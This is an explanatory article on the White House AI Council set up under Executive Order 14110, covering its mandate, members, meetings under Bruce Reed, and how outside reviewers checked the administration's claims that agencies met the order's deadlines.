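# The White House AI Council under Executive Order 14110

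## What the order created: the Council's mandate, members and powers

The White House Artificial Intelligence Council was a committee of senior United States officials whose job was to coordinate federal policy on artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden established it on October 30, 2023, in Section 12 of *Executive Order 14110*, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial ...". Its chair was the deputy chief of staff for policy, then Bruce Reed, and its members included the heads of most cabinet departments. It lasted just under fifteen months, until President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

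Executive Order 14110 assigns nearly every task to a particular official, and very few of those tasks involve the Council. Federal agencies did a great deal of work under the order, but the Council does not deserve credit for all of it.

### An order made of deadlines

An executive order is a written direction from the president to the executive branch, and Congress does not vote on it. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) traces its legal force to the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution and to powers delegated by Congress. A later president can generally revoke it. In Section 4.2, Biden used delegated power under the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. Section 12, which created the Council at the president's discretion, cites no statute.

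Most of the order assigns tasks to federal officials. A typical task has a deliverable, a deadline counted in days from signing, and often a list of other officials to consult. Section 4.3, for example, gave the Treasury secretary 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), divides the text more finely and counts 150 requirements, 42 of them without a deadline. Of the 108 with deadlines, 94% were due within a year and nearly a fifth within 90 days.

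The tasks also required agencies to work together. To write a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and similar material, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science staff, had to consult eight other named officials, from the secretary of state to the director of national intelligence. With a hundred or so tasks to carry out, the agencies fairly clearly needed some kind of coordinating body.

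### Section 12, clause by clause

Section 12(a) places the Council in the Executive Office of the President, the group of staffs that serve the president directly. It directs the Council to coordinate agencies' activities to ensure the effective "formulation, development, communication, industry engagement related to, and timely implementation ..." AI-related policies. These include the order's own policies but are not limited to them, so on paper the Council could have taken up an AI question that appears nowhere else in the order.

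The Council's mandate covered a wide range of subjects, but its assigned task was to "coordinate". Law firms briefing their clients that autumn used stronger verbs. Pillsbury wrote that the chair would "direct the efforts of the agencies", and Holland & Knight (2023) described the Council as overseeing implementation. Section 12 uses neither "direct" nor "oversee", although the drafters did use "oversee" in Section 4.8, for a different job that they gave to the same deputy chief of staff. The choice of verb matters only so much, because a deputy chief of staff who speaks for the president can coordinate quite forcefully. But that force comes from the president, and nothing in Section 12 adds to it.

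Section 12(b) makes the Assistant to the President and Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy the chair, so a successor to Reed in that post would have become chair automatically. Section 12(c) lists 28 other members.

| Group | Named members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of cabinet departments | State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Agriculture, Commerce, Labor, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Transportation, Energy, Education, Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security | 14 |
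| Heads of other agencies | Small Business Administration, Agency for International Development, National Science Foundation | 3 |
| Intelligence and military | Director of National Intelligence, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 |
| White House and Executive Office | Directors of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OSTP and the Gender Policy Council; the president's advisers on national security, economic policy and domestic policy; the vice president's chief of staff; the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers; the National Cyber Director | 9 |

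(The Congressional Research Service has a slip in its version of this list: where the order has the economic policy adviser, item 22 has a "Director of the Council of Economic Advisors", so that council turns up twice.)

The order lists the Council's members "or their designees", so any member could send someone else, and Section 12 sets no minimum rank for the substitute. Section 10.1 did set one for a separate council on agencies' own use of AI, requiring an official at assistant secretary level or equivalent until each agency had appointed a permanent representative. "Cabinet-level" therefore fairly describes who was entitled to sit on the Council, but not necessarily who would attend.

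The gaps in the list are a bit odd. The Interior Department was the only one of the fifteen cabinet departments without a seat, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had none either. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, also had no seat, although Stanford HAI identified it as one of the agencies with many tasks under the order. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, had no seat despite having its own actions to complete by set dates.

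Agencies left off the Council could still have duties under the order. The Stanford HAI tracker of the order, for example, lists the EPA among the "sector risk management agencies", which oversee the security of particular kinds of critical infrastructure. Section 4.3 gave the relevant ones 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. Biden gave no reason in the order for leaving agencies off the Council, and the omissions may have mattered little, because the last item in the membership clause allowed the chair to "designate or invite" the heads of other agencies and offices as needed.

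That item also covers independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, and it matters more for them. Congress made these agencies partly independent of the president. Section 3 of the order excludes them from the definition of "agency", and elsewhere the order mostly "encourages" them to consider using powers they already have. The chair could invite a regulator to join the discussion without claiming the authority to give it orders.

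Under Section 12(d) the chair could also create subgroups, made up only of members or their designees. With 28 members and a hundred-odd deadlines, small groups were probably the only practical way to handle detailed business, but the order itself did not create any. The Council's function included engaging with industry, but industry's seats were on a separate body, the AI Safety and Security Board. Section 4.3 required the homeland security secretary to establish that board with experts from companies, universities and government.

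### What Section 12 leaves out

The order, which runs 36 pages in the Federal Register, names the Council only in Section 12, so that section is the Council's entire written mandate. It gives the Council no budget, staff, meeting schedule or rule for settling disagreements, and does not require it to publish anything. The order assigns the Council no action with a deadline and requires no agency to send it a report. The required reports went to the president, the national security adviser, OMB or a cabinet secretary.

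*Executive Order 14036* (2021), Biden's earlier order on economic competition, created a White House Competition Council with a similar structure but a more detailed charter. Like the AI Council, it had a senior presidential aide as chair, cabinet members, and optional subgroups. The order also required the council to meet twice a year unless its chair found a meeting unnecessary, and each agency to pay its own costs of taking part. Each member had 30 days to designate a senior official to work with the council and answer for the agency's efforts on competition. The agriculture secretary had 180 days to submit a plan to the council's chair.

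None of this is in Section 12. The most important omission is probably the responsible official, because a chair who knows whom to call about a late action is in a much better position than one who has to find out. The other omissions may matter less than they seem to. The Competition Council's meeting rule had an escape clause, and a White House aide does not need an executive order to call a meeting or borrow some staff. Section 12's omissions therefore cannot show that the AI Council was idle or alone, but they do mean that nobody outside could point to a meeting or a report that the Council owed them.

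Section 13 provides that nothing in the order impairs the authority that the law grants to a department, an agency or its head. If a statute gave a decision to the commerce secretary, the decision stayed with the secretary even if the Council disagreed. The same section protects OMB's functions relating to budgetary, administrative and legislative proposals, makes the order subject to available funds, and denies outsiders any right to enforce it in court. A company or a civil rights group could not have sued if an agency missed a deadline or the Council never met.

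This is stock language. The same provisions open the final section of the White House's *Revocation of Executive Order on Competition*, which later revoked the order that created the Competition Council. Their inclusion in Section 13 therefore doesn't show that the drafters wanted a weak AI Council in particular. Whatever they intended, Section 12 gave the Council no power to command an agency head. The Council could press the agency head, and if that failed, its chair could take the matter to the president.

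### The bodies it had to work with

Elsewhere in the order, Biden set up other groups to do much of the coordinating that a reader might expect of the Council.

The largest overlap was with what became the Chief AI Officers Council. Section 10.1 required the director of OMB, the office that sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI, to convene and chair an interagency council within 60 days, with the director of OSTP as vice chair. This council covered the government's own use of AI outside national security systems, including software used by federal employees and algorithms in benefit programs. The AI Council, in effect, covered AI policy as a whole. The second council's membership was broader in one respect, because it included the large agencies listed in a financial management statute, 31 U.S.C. 901(b). Among them are Interior, the EPA, the Office of Personnel Management and the General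 Services Administration, none of which had a named seat on the AI Council.

The order assigned hiring to an AI and Technology Talent Task Force. Section 10.2 gave the deputy chief of staff for policy, who also chaired the Council, 45 days to convene it. The task force had its own clause in the order and was not a subgroup of the Council. Its members included the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the president's personnel chief and a representative of OMB's interagency council. Unlike the Council, which had no reporting deadline, the task force had to report to the president within 180 days on progress in building up AI expertise across government, with recommendations.

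For military and intelligence uses of AI, Section 4.8 set up a separate interagency process, led by the national security adviser and, again, the deputy chief of staff for policy. They had 270 days to submit a draft national security memorandum on AI to the president. The draft had to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety. It also had to order action against the threat from adversaries' use of AI.

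The administration released the memorandum in October 2024. According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), it was meant to speed up the use of advanced AI for national security while protecting human rights and democratic values, and to advance international agreement on governing AI. It also made the AI Safety Institute the center of the government's testing of advanced models and empowered it to work with the national security and intelligence agencies.

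The order does not mention that institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on November 1, 2023, two days after the signing, according to the Stanford HAI tracker. She put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. One of its purposes was to help carry out the order, which had given NIST a long assignment on guidelines and testing for AI models. But the institute had no seat on the Council and no formal link to it. It reported through the department to the commerce secretary, who was one of the 28 members. It was acting as part of the Commerce Department when it later signed testing agreements with two leading AI developers.

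The order gives the deputy chief of staff for policy three roles: convening the talent task force, jointly overseeing the memorandum process, and chairing the Council. The first two each require a specific product by a specific date, but the role of chair comes with neither. Some of Reed's work on AI in those months therefore had a more specific basis in the order than anything he did as chair.

### One task from start to finish: memorandum M-24-10

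Section 10.1(b) required the OMB director to issue guidance to agencies on their own use of AI within 150 days of the order's signing, by March 28, 2024. The director had to coordinate with OSTP and consult the new interagency council. That council was due within 60 days of signing, so it would have about three months to comment on a draft.

The White House also decided much of the guidance's content in advance. The guidance had to require every agency to designate a Chief AI Officer within 60 days of its release. It also had to set minimum safeguards for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, drawing where appropriate on a list that included assessing data quality, checking for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use, and offering human review of adverse decisions. The large agencies on the statutory list had to write AI strategies and create internal boards to govern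 AI.

OMB issued the resulting guidance as memorandum M-24-10, which the Congressional Research Service dates to March 28, 2024, the last day allowed. OMB then had 60 days to develop a method for tracking agencies' progress and 180 days to develop a way to align government contracts for AI with the memorandum. NIST had 90 days to produce tools to support the minimum safeguards. Agencies also had to issue plans for complying with the memorandum. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* later reviewed whether this and other requirements had been met.

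OMB's guidance also affected programs that OMB does not run. Section 7.2 required the health secretary to publish a plan, taking that guidance into account, on how states and localities use automated systems to distribute public benefits. The department shared the plan on April 29, 2024, a month after the memorandum. According to the Stanford HAI tracker, the plan explained how M-24-10's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI applied to benefits. The Agriculture Department issued a framework for its nutrition programs the same day, under a parallel instruction.

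The order did not require anyone to consult the AI Council or get its approval at any step in this sequence. The directors of OMB and OSTP and the health and agriculture secretaries were all members, so the Council was an obvious place to raise a dispute over the draft or ask why a department was running late. But the director of OMB had the written responsibility for tracking a department's progress if it was slow to appoint its Chief AI Officer. The Council's role depended on how its chair chose to interpret the words "timely implementation".

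## How the Council worked: Bruce Reed and the recorded meetings

Section 12 left nearly everything about how the Council would work to its chair, Bruce Reed. When Biden signed the order, Reed had been running the administration's AI policy for several months, partly through a small standing meeting of senior officials. The Council was larger and included most of the cabinet. Public records document two Council meetings, on December 12, 2023, and January 29, 2024.

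### Reed's route to AI

Reed was 63 in 2023 and had spent most of his career on domestic policy. Politico profiled him the week of the order in *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, after two interviews it called rare. He had written speeches for Senator Al Gore and then worked for the Democratic Leadership Council, which tried to move the Democratic Party toward the center. In Bill Clinton's White House, he worked on welfare reform and the 1994 crime bill, and rose to run the Domestic Policy Council. In 2011 he became chief of staff to Vice President Biden.

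Reed's interest in technology policy began with social media, which he thought was isolating people and coarsening politics. He allowed his children to use Neopets but not Facebook. From 2015 to 2020 he advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children. According to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025), he was a lead negotiator of California's 2018 consumer privacy law. In 2020 he and the group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, published an essay calling for Congress to repeal and replace Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

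Reed was one of three deputy chiefs of staff in Biden's White House. He handled policy, while the other two handled operations and the implementation of laws Congress had passed. Tim Wu, who worked there on competition policy, told Politico that at their first meeting in early 2021, Reed wrote a list of technology problems on a card, with AI last, and handed it to him.

### From voluntary commitments to the order

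AI had become a high priority by the spring of 2023, when Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had Reed develop the administration's AI strategy. Reed invited in Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology. They warned him that new AI tools would soon be able to find holes in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed was already receptive to such concerns, having helped set up the Center in 2018, and he said the meeting strengthened his belief that AI could shake the foundations of American life.

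On May 4, Reed and other officials met the heads of leading AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The White House (2023) listed Vice President Kamala Harris, the commerce secretary and the president's science, security and economic advisers among the participants. Officials asked the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a text, and in July the White House announced voluntary commitments, including outside testing of AI models before release.

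Some critics called the commitments toothless. Administration officials answered that the commitments were what was possible in a month, which is a fair point about speed but doesn't answer the complaint about enforcement. The order partly addressed that complaint. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that it built on the commitments and required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

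Reed led the drafting of the order. He also chaired a meeting on AI in the White House's Roosevelt Room, scheduled three times a week. According to Politico, the regular attendees were Lael Brainard, the president's economic adviser; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Arati Prabhakar, the science adviser; and Shuwanza Goff, who handled relations with Congress. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had also taken part. The full cabinet discussed AI twice before the order, and at a session that summer its members tried ChatGPT. One member asked it to make a bioweapon, but it could not.

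This small meeting is probably the best available clue to how the White House coordinated AI policy from day to day. It included most of the people Reed would need to settle an argument, and it met far more often than any cabinet body could. However, Politico described the meeting as it was in the week of the order, and it is unclear whether it continued once the Council existed.

Others may also deserve credit for the order. A 2024 profile, *Arati Prabhakar*, suggests that Biden might not have signed it if Prabhakar had not shown him ChatGPT about six months earlier. The Blaze, citing NBC News, reported that former president Barack Obama also gave input, keeping in touch with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. Profiles tend to overstate their subjects' importance, but these accounts don't really conflict. Prabhakar's demonstration may well have caught the president's interest, and Reed got the long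 text through the departments.

### Risk, speed and the choice of chair

In public, Reed talked mostly about trust. He told Politico that voice cloning kept him up at night because people would stop answering the phone if they could not tell a real caller from a fake one. He said the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". People in AI policy were then arguing over whether to focus on present harms, such as biased hiring software, or on possible catastrophes from future systems. Reed said his job was "to lose sleep over both".

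Rob Atkinson, who had worked with Reed in the 1990s and by then ran a tech-friendly think tank, said the country was in a "tech panic cycle" and that the White House should have cautioned against the panic instead of joining in.

Biden pushed for speed. Zients told Boak and O'Brien that the president had said, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden and Reed both thought the government had been late to deal with social media. The Thursday before the signing, Biden went over the order with his aides in the Oval Office for 70 minutes, in a meeting scheduled for 30.

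Biden did not explain in the order why he gave the chair to a deputy chief of staff instead of a scientist or a security official. The simplest explanation is that Reed was already doing the job. There was also a good practical reason to keep him. Politico reported that national security officials were fixated on Chinese and Russian military uses of AI, while economic officials worried that foreign governments would copy American rules and stifle American companies. Sullivan or Brainard would have chaired the council as a party to that dispute. Prabhakar would not have, but her office handled science and technology, and the order also covered housing, labor and criminal justice.

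Reed's authority came from his closeness to the president. Alondra Nelson, who had reported to him while leading OSTP, called him Biden's "avatar" on technology. Reed chaired the Council but could give it only part of his time, because he was also deputy chief of staff. In that job he oversaw policy development across the administration, including the State of the Union address, and often traveled with Biden.

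### December 12, 2023: the first meeting

The Hill's *Biden administration holds first White House AI council meeting* (2023), the main account of the Council's first meeting, puts it on a Tuesday. The exact date comes from the Department of Labor's calendar for Julie Su, the acting labor secretary, which has a confirmed entry for "First AI Council Convening with Bruce Reed" on Tuesday, December 12, from 11:30 to 1:00.

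The White House AI Council is easy to confuse with the Chief AI Officers Council, OMB's separate body for agencies' own use of AI. The Chief AI Officers Council held its first meeting that day, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Kicks Off First Chief AI Officers Council Meeting* (2023).

At the AI Council's meeting, the president's national security team gave a classified intelligence briefing on AI's capabilities and its international dimensions. The officials also discussed how to:

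- bring AI talent and expertise into the government
- test new models for safety
- prevent fraud, discrimination and risks to privacy

They also discussed the new AI Safety Institute. The order had already assigned nearly all of these matters to a specific person or group. Hiring, for instance, belonged to Reed's talent task force.

The Hill named nine people at the meeting besides Reed. Seven led departments: Antony Blinken (State), Raimondo (Commerce), Xavier Becerra (Health and Human Services), Pete Buttigieg (Transportation), Jennifer Granholm (Energy), Denis McDonough (Veterans Affairs) and Su. The other two were Prabhakar and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence. At least half of the 14 department heads on the Council therefore came in person instead of sending a designee. The number may have been higher, because The Hill did not present its list as complete.

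The Hill got its account from one unnamed White House official, and White House officials have an interest in making such a meeting sound high-level and busy. Su's calendar supports the date and her plan to attend, but it doesn't show what anyone said. No minutes have surfaced, and the official described topics but no decisions. The Council may have settled a dispute between departments that day, or it may only have heard a briefing.

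### January 29, 2024: the second meeting

The Council met again on a Monday, the day after the order's 90-day deadlines fell due, to review agencies' progress on those actions, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces Key AI Actions Following October Executive Order* (2024). In a statement quoted in a news story carried by Insurance Journal, Reed said Biden's "directive to us is move fast and fix things". Reed, who had complained for years about the damage Facebook caused, was playing on the company's old motto, "move fast and break things".

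Su's Department of Labor calendar lists the meeting from 10 to 11. A virtual preparation session for a pension board meeting overlaps the second half, so she may not have stayed to the end. By Stanford HAI's count, about 20 of the order's actions were due by then, which left about three minutes for each if the Council went through them one at a time.

The White House released *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) on the day of the meeting. It says that Reed "will convene" the Council, but that agencies had already "reported" their results. The White House had evidently collected those results before the Council met, so the hour-long meeting looks more like a public checkpoint than a working session. It may still have given secretaries a reason to finish late tasks before they faced the president's deputy chief of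 staff, though no participant has described this effect.

### After January

The unnamed official told The Hill that the Council would meet regularly. It may have done so, but the documented meetings stop at two.

Su appears to have planned to attend both known meetings, so her later calendars offer some evidence of whether there were others. Her Department of Labor calendars for April through July 2024 have no entry naming the Council, although she went to the White House on April 30 for an announcement on AI and workers' rights.

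This is weak evidence that the Council had stopped meeting. The four months cover only about a third of the time the Council had left, and Su could have sent a designee. The department also withheld the titles of some entries, including an hour-long appointment for which Su traveled to the White House on June 13, which may or may not have been a Council meeting.

On July 26, 2024, 270 days after the signing, senior staff briefed Biden on AI. The White House (2024) said that they discussed national security and research, and that the president evaluated progress on the order. It did not mention the Council. Su was on her way back from a labor ministers' meeting in Brazil that day. The White House published progress reports at intervals through the year. The January report coincided with a Council meeting, but that isn't enough to infer that the Council also met around the time of the others.

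These calendars and White House statements do not mention any subgroups of the Council either.

### The data center task force

By September 2024 the White House faced a new problem because AI companies wanted very large data centers, which need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. Reed, Zients, Brainard, Sullivan, Granholm and Raimondo met industry leaders to discuss it. The White House listed 12 of them, including Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with executives from power companies.

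Afterwards the administration announced a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure to coordinate policy across government. The National Economic Council, the National Security Council and Reed's office were to lead it. The task force would work with the industry to identify opportunities, help agencies get adequate resources, and look for legal powers the government could use or would need Congress to change. It would also designate a single point of contact in each agency, which Section 12 had not done for the AI Council.

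Formally, this work belonged to the AI Council or one of its subgroups, but the White House did not mention the Council in the announcement. The choice makes some sense, because data center policy involves power lines and permits as much as AI, and the roundtable included two senior climate advisers who had no seats on the Council. Still, Reed's office responded to a new AI coordination problem by helping to set up a separate body.

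### What participants said afterwards

Reed returned to Common Sense Media in March 2025 to run its AI work, with a focus on the safety of children and families. Its announcement credited him with leading the government-wide effort that produced the voluntary commitments and the order, but did not mention the Council. His contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, *Bruce Reed*, says that he "oversaw national AI policy" and does not mention the Council either. A former chair might be expected to mention a body that he considered central to his work, though short biographies leave out a lot.

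Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, has talked at more length about another part of the administration's record, the October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he traced them to a small group of officials who arrived at the White House in 2021. The restrictions were among the administration's most consequential AI policies and were in force a year before the Council existed.

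## What the White House reported and what outsiders could confirm

The White House published four progress reports on the order in 2024, and each time it said that agencies had finished everything due by then. Outside reviewers confirmed much of this but not all, partly because agencies kept some results private and partly because the White House used the word "complete" loosely. Very little of the evidence from the White House or the reviewers concerns the Council.

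### Four reports of full completion

On January 29, 2024, the day of the Council's second meeting, the White House reported that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. Among the results it highlighted:

- The Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report their safety-test results.
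- Commerce had proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers train the most powerful models.
- Nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security their assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure, such as the electric grid.
- The National Science Foundation had launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and models for researchers and students.

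MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, counted nearly 30 finished tasks in the report, including three done early and seven that had no specific deadline.

The White House made the same claim on April 29 for the 180-day tasks, which included guidance on AI in housing and public benefits, and on July 26 for the 270-day tasks, which included final NIST guidance on the risks of generative AI. On the order's first anniversary, it announced that agencies had "completed on schedule each action" for the year, "more than one hundred in all". Stanford HAI counted about 101 requirements with deadlines in the first year, so the White House was claiming that agencies had met all of them.

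| Report | Tasks the White House called complete | AI hires so far | Council named in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2024 | All due within 90 days | No total given | Yes |
| April 29, 2024 | All due within 180 days | Over 150 | No |
| July 26, 2024 | All due within 270 days | Over 200 | No |
| October 30, 2024 | All due within the year, "more than one hundred" | Over 250 | No |

The hiring figure is the easiest to follow through the series, and it seems plausible. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked about it for *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024). OMB reported over 150 hires and said that, as of April, the government was on track to add 94 more by summer. That would have made roughly 245, so hiring ran close to plan, perhaps a little behind. In April, however, the White House counted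 "AI and AI-enabling professionals", a group that could include lawyers, program managers and recruiters, and by October it was calling them all "AI practitioners".

The January report mentions the Council but credits the agencies with the work, as did Axios (2024) in its coverage. The October review names the Chief AI Officers Council, the AI Safety and Security Board and the new data center task force, but not the White House AI Council. *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Mintz, goes through the year's products department by department and doesn't name the Council either. So there are no grounds for calling the October review the Council's own work.

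### What "complete" meant

The White House counted whether agencies had done what the order required by its deadlines, and sometimes the order required very little. An agency could finish a task on time without publishing the result, or publish it without changing how anyone builds or uses AI.

For example, the order told Commerce to "propose regulations" for cloud companies, so the task was complete once Commerce proposed them, even though the companies had no new duty yet. Another task gave the Technology Modernization Board, which helps fund agencies' computer projects, 30 days to "consider" giving AI projects priority. Officials told GAO that the board had considered this verbally at two meetings in November 2023, and GAO marked the requirement as fully implemented.

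In July the White House listed as complete a Commerce Department study of AI models with openly available weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify it without the developer's permission. The White House said agencies had "prepared and will soon release" the study. Section 4.6 of the order required the commerce secretary to submit the study to the president but not to publish it, so an unpublished study could have met the deadline if Biden had received it. By October the White House listed it as released.

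Some of the April entries are harder to defend. The White House listed as a completed action that the Defense Department had "made progress on a pilot" of AI for finding flaws in military software, although Section 4.3 had given the department 180 days to complete that pilot. The list also included meetings that the Energy Department had "prepared" for the next several months. NIST's draft guidelines were also on the list, but they were ahead of schedule because the final versions were not due until July.

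The clearest exception to the perfect record the White House reported comes from GAO. The order gave the General Services Administration (GSA) 90 days to "develop and issue" a framework for prioritizing chatbots, coding assistants and image generators in FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. The framework was due on January 28, 2024, and GSA issued it on June 27, five months late. Yet the White House said in April that agencies had completed every 90-day action on time, and in October that they had completed every action on schedule. GAO wrote that GSA "finalized" the framework in June, so the White House may have been counting an earlier draft.

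Changes in practice took longer still. In April the White House announced a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar material, so that sellers could spot sequences useful for making a biological weapon. The framework only encouraged sellers to screen. Its main effect was to come through federal agencies, which would require the researchers they fund to buy from sellers that followed it. In October the White House said this requirement would start in 2025.

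The blogger Zvi, in *On the Executive Order*, had predicted much of this after reading the order on October 31, 2023: "It mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government." That was a fair description of the text, but some of the reports led to further action. For example, Homeland Security used the nine agencies' risk assessments to write safety guidelines for the companies and utilities that run critical infrastructure. The guidelines were not binding, but they were the department's first on AI for those operators.

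### The Defense Production Act and safety-test reporting

The reporting requirement for AI developers was one of the few parts of the order that put a direct duty on private companies. Section 4.2 required the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to impose it within 90 days using the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to demand information from companies. On January 26, 2024, Raimondo described the requirement as a survey in which companies would have to inform the department "every time they train a new large language model".

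The order's reporting requirements covered only very large models and computing clusters. Until Commerce set its own definitions, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days at full speed.

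Developers had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who held a model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful

Until NIST had written testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, influence operations and a model's ability to copy itself. The section did not require them to run those tests or to get permission before releasing a model.

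The White House called this requirement complete in January. Stanford HAI rated it "in progress" in its tracker, because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply and the work of collecting and evaluating information would continue indefinitely. In October the White House reported that companies had notified Commerce of their test results, training plans and clusters. Commerce had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September but had not yet made it final.

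Stanford HAI noted that companies, lobbyists and members of Congress also resisted the requirement. Critics called it overreach, arguing that Congress had written the act to secure supplies for national defense and that Biden was using it to supervise a commercial technology Congress had not voted to regulate. The administration justified the reports in Section 4.2 as serving national defense and protecting critical infrastructure. That seems reasonable for tests on biological weapons and hacking, but it is harder to argue for a company that had to report because it passed the computing threshold with a model for ordinary office work.

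### Stanford's line-by-line check

Stanford researchers made the most detailed outside check of the progress reports. They compared what the White House said about each of the order's 150 requirements with public evidence from other sources, such as agency announcements, official documents and news stories. They marked a requirement "implemented" only if this evidence showed that the agency had done all of it.

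Stanford HAI published the first results in *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), using evidence up to February 8. Of the 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House called complete, the researchers confirmed 11 as fully implemented, rated eight as in progress, and could not verify two. They reported a 90% success rate by counting the eight in progress. The White House had claimed completion, so the better figure is 11 out of 21, or 52%, which Stanford HAI used in its later summary.

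At 180 days, the researchers could confirm 49 of 69 requirements, or 71%. They last updated the tracker on June 18, 2024, so it does not cover the July and October claims.

Some tasks that outsiders could not confirm may still have been done, since agencies could complete work without putting it online. In February, for example, Stanford researchers found nothing beyond the White House's statement to confirm that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI and asked several advisory committees for advice. In April, the White House said that the health department had developed a strategy for AI in health care, but by the end of May the researchers had found only a request for information from one of the department's divisions.

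In some cases there was a good reason not to publish. Stanford HAI accepted that releasing the infrastructure risk assessments could endanger national security, and that even a list of late agencies might show an adversary where the government was unprepared. The tight deadlines also left little time for publication. Neither reason justifies very well the lack of public information about an advisory committee on transportation.

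The other common complaint was that agencies assessed their own progress and the White House compiled the results. The press and industry mostly repeated those results. SIIA is a software trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta. Its *Recap on Implementation of the AI Executive Order at 270 Days* said that agencies had "reportedly" completed everything, and SIIA applauded. In the administration's defense, earlier presidents had published far less. When Stanford HAI examined previous federal requirements on AI in 2022, it could verify fewer than 40% of them. Its researchers called the January report a welcome change, and they would have had much less to check without the White House's list of claims.

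Mintz listed two overdue Copyright Office reports on AI as outstanding actions under the order. These probably should not count against the agencies, because the office belongs to the Library of Congress, which is part of the legislative branch, so Biden could not give it a deadline.

Stanford and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) both tracked the order. Stanford CRFM's *The AI Executive Order through the lens of the AI Index* (2024) pointed readers to CSET's tracker. Like the Congressional Research Service's summary for lawmakers, both trackers covered the order's requirements but did not assess the Council's role in meeting them.

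### New officers, little new money

Stanford researchers and a federal advisory agency on administrative procedure later studied the agencies. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched public records for 266 agencies as of October 20, 2024, and interviewed some Chief AI Officers. They checked whether agencies had named a Chief AI Officer, published a plan to comply with M-24-10, and asked Congress for money.

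Of 35 large agencies, 33 had publicly named their chief AI officer and 30 had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. By comparison, only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans required under a 2019 order. Among the 24 biggest agencies, 19 posted their plans on time and the other five did so within weeks. The late plans do not contradict the White House's claim of a perfect record, because OMB's memorandum set the deadline, not the order.

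Across all 266 agencies, however, only 80 had publicly named an officer, and 89% of those officers already had another major job, such as chief information officer. Just one came from outside government. About 65% of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. The rest, excluding the Defense Department, requested an average of $270,000 to support the officer's work. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its own AI office.

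Wang and colleagues acknowledged that giving the job to an existing official was practical when time and money were short, and that an uncertain budget may have discouraged requests. The administration could also point to 250 hires and new powers for agencies to hire AI specialists directly. Still, an information chief with a full-time job and no extra money probably could not do much more than get the plan written. Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how they were implementing safeguards.

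### GAO's audits and the Council's meetings

GAO could examine internal documents and interview officials, which Stanford could not do for most of its tracker. For its 2024 audit, GAO chose 13 requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. It found all 13 fully implemented. This is some evidence that agencies had done more than Stanford could see from outside. But all 13 came from the sections on managing AI, hiring and implementation, so the audit did not check the White House's claims about safety testing or critical infrastructure.

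GAO also applied a fairly lenient standard. It did not mark down the FedRAMP framework for being late, and it passed OMB's instructions for listing agencies' uses of AI even though OMB had issued the existing version before Biden signed the order and had only drafted the new one.

One of the 13 requirements was to establish the White House AI Council, so GAO's review is the only one of these outside checks that rated the Council. GAO counted the requirement as met because the Council had been established. It wrote that the government was now "better positioned" to coordinate AI work across agencies, but gave no example of a dispute the Council had settled or a task it had kept from failing.

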